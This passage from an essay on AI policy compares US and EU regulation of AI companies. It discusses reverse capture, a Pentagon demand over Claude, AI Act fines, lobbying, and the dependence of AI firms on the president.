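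*Asset Managers, Presidential Power, and the Risk of Reverse Capture*, by the legal scholars Hamdani and Lund, describes reverse capture, in which a government presses private firms to advance its own agenda. The paper is about large investment managers, but the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes follows a similar logic.

Singh and Reuel argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies in general can also influence each other at the same time. Huang needed Trump's help to return, and Trump wanted Nvidia's share price to recover. A small developer whose failure would not move the stock market lacks that influence over a president.

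### The European contrast

Good relations with Trump give a company no power over the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $47 billion, Anthropic's pace in May 2026. A company can avoid these rules only by staying out of the EU market.

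Industry influences regulation in Europe too. Birhane and colleagues cite evidence that the EU's technology bills attract more corporate lobbying than its other laws. They also report that officials weakened the code of practice for general-purpose models with each draft, until its protections for human rights became optional. Trump can also put pressure on Brussels from outside, as he did in August 2025 when he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harm American technology companies. The contrast with Washington is therefore weaker on industry capture than on dependence on the president. The Commission has to apply a published law, and a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts without first repairing its relations with a head of state.

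### Which description fits which part of policy

State safety laws are the clearest examples of arm's-length regulation. They are public and apply generally, and the industry has lost several fights over them. New York's and Colorado's laws are less clear examples because both states weakened them.

The voluntary parts of federal safety policy for new models come closest to weak-rule capture. The 2023 commitments and the September accord contained little that the companies were unwilling to promise. But gridlock in Congress and Trump's dislike of regulation might have produced much the same rules without lobbying, so capture is a reasonable suspicion, though it is not yet established.

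AI companies are dependent on the president in decisions about military contracts, emergency limits on models, chip exports and public stakes. Officials can use these decisions to help or harm a single company without a new law, and they have done both. Judges, Congress and the stock market limit this dependence by restraining the president, but a decision usually affects a company before any of them act. A licensing statute with published standards and appeals would move emergency limits on models towards arm's-length regulation, so developers have a reason to want one even if it is strict.
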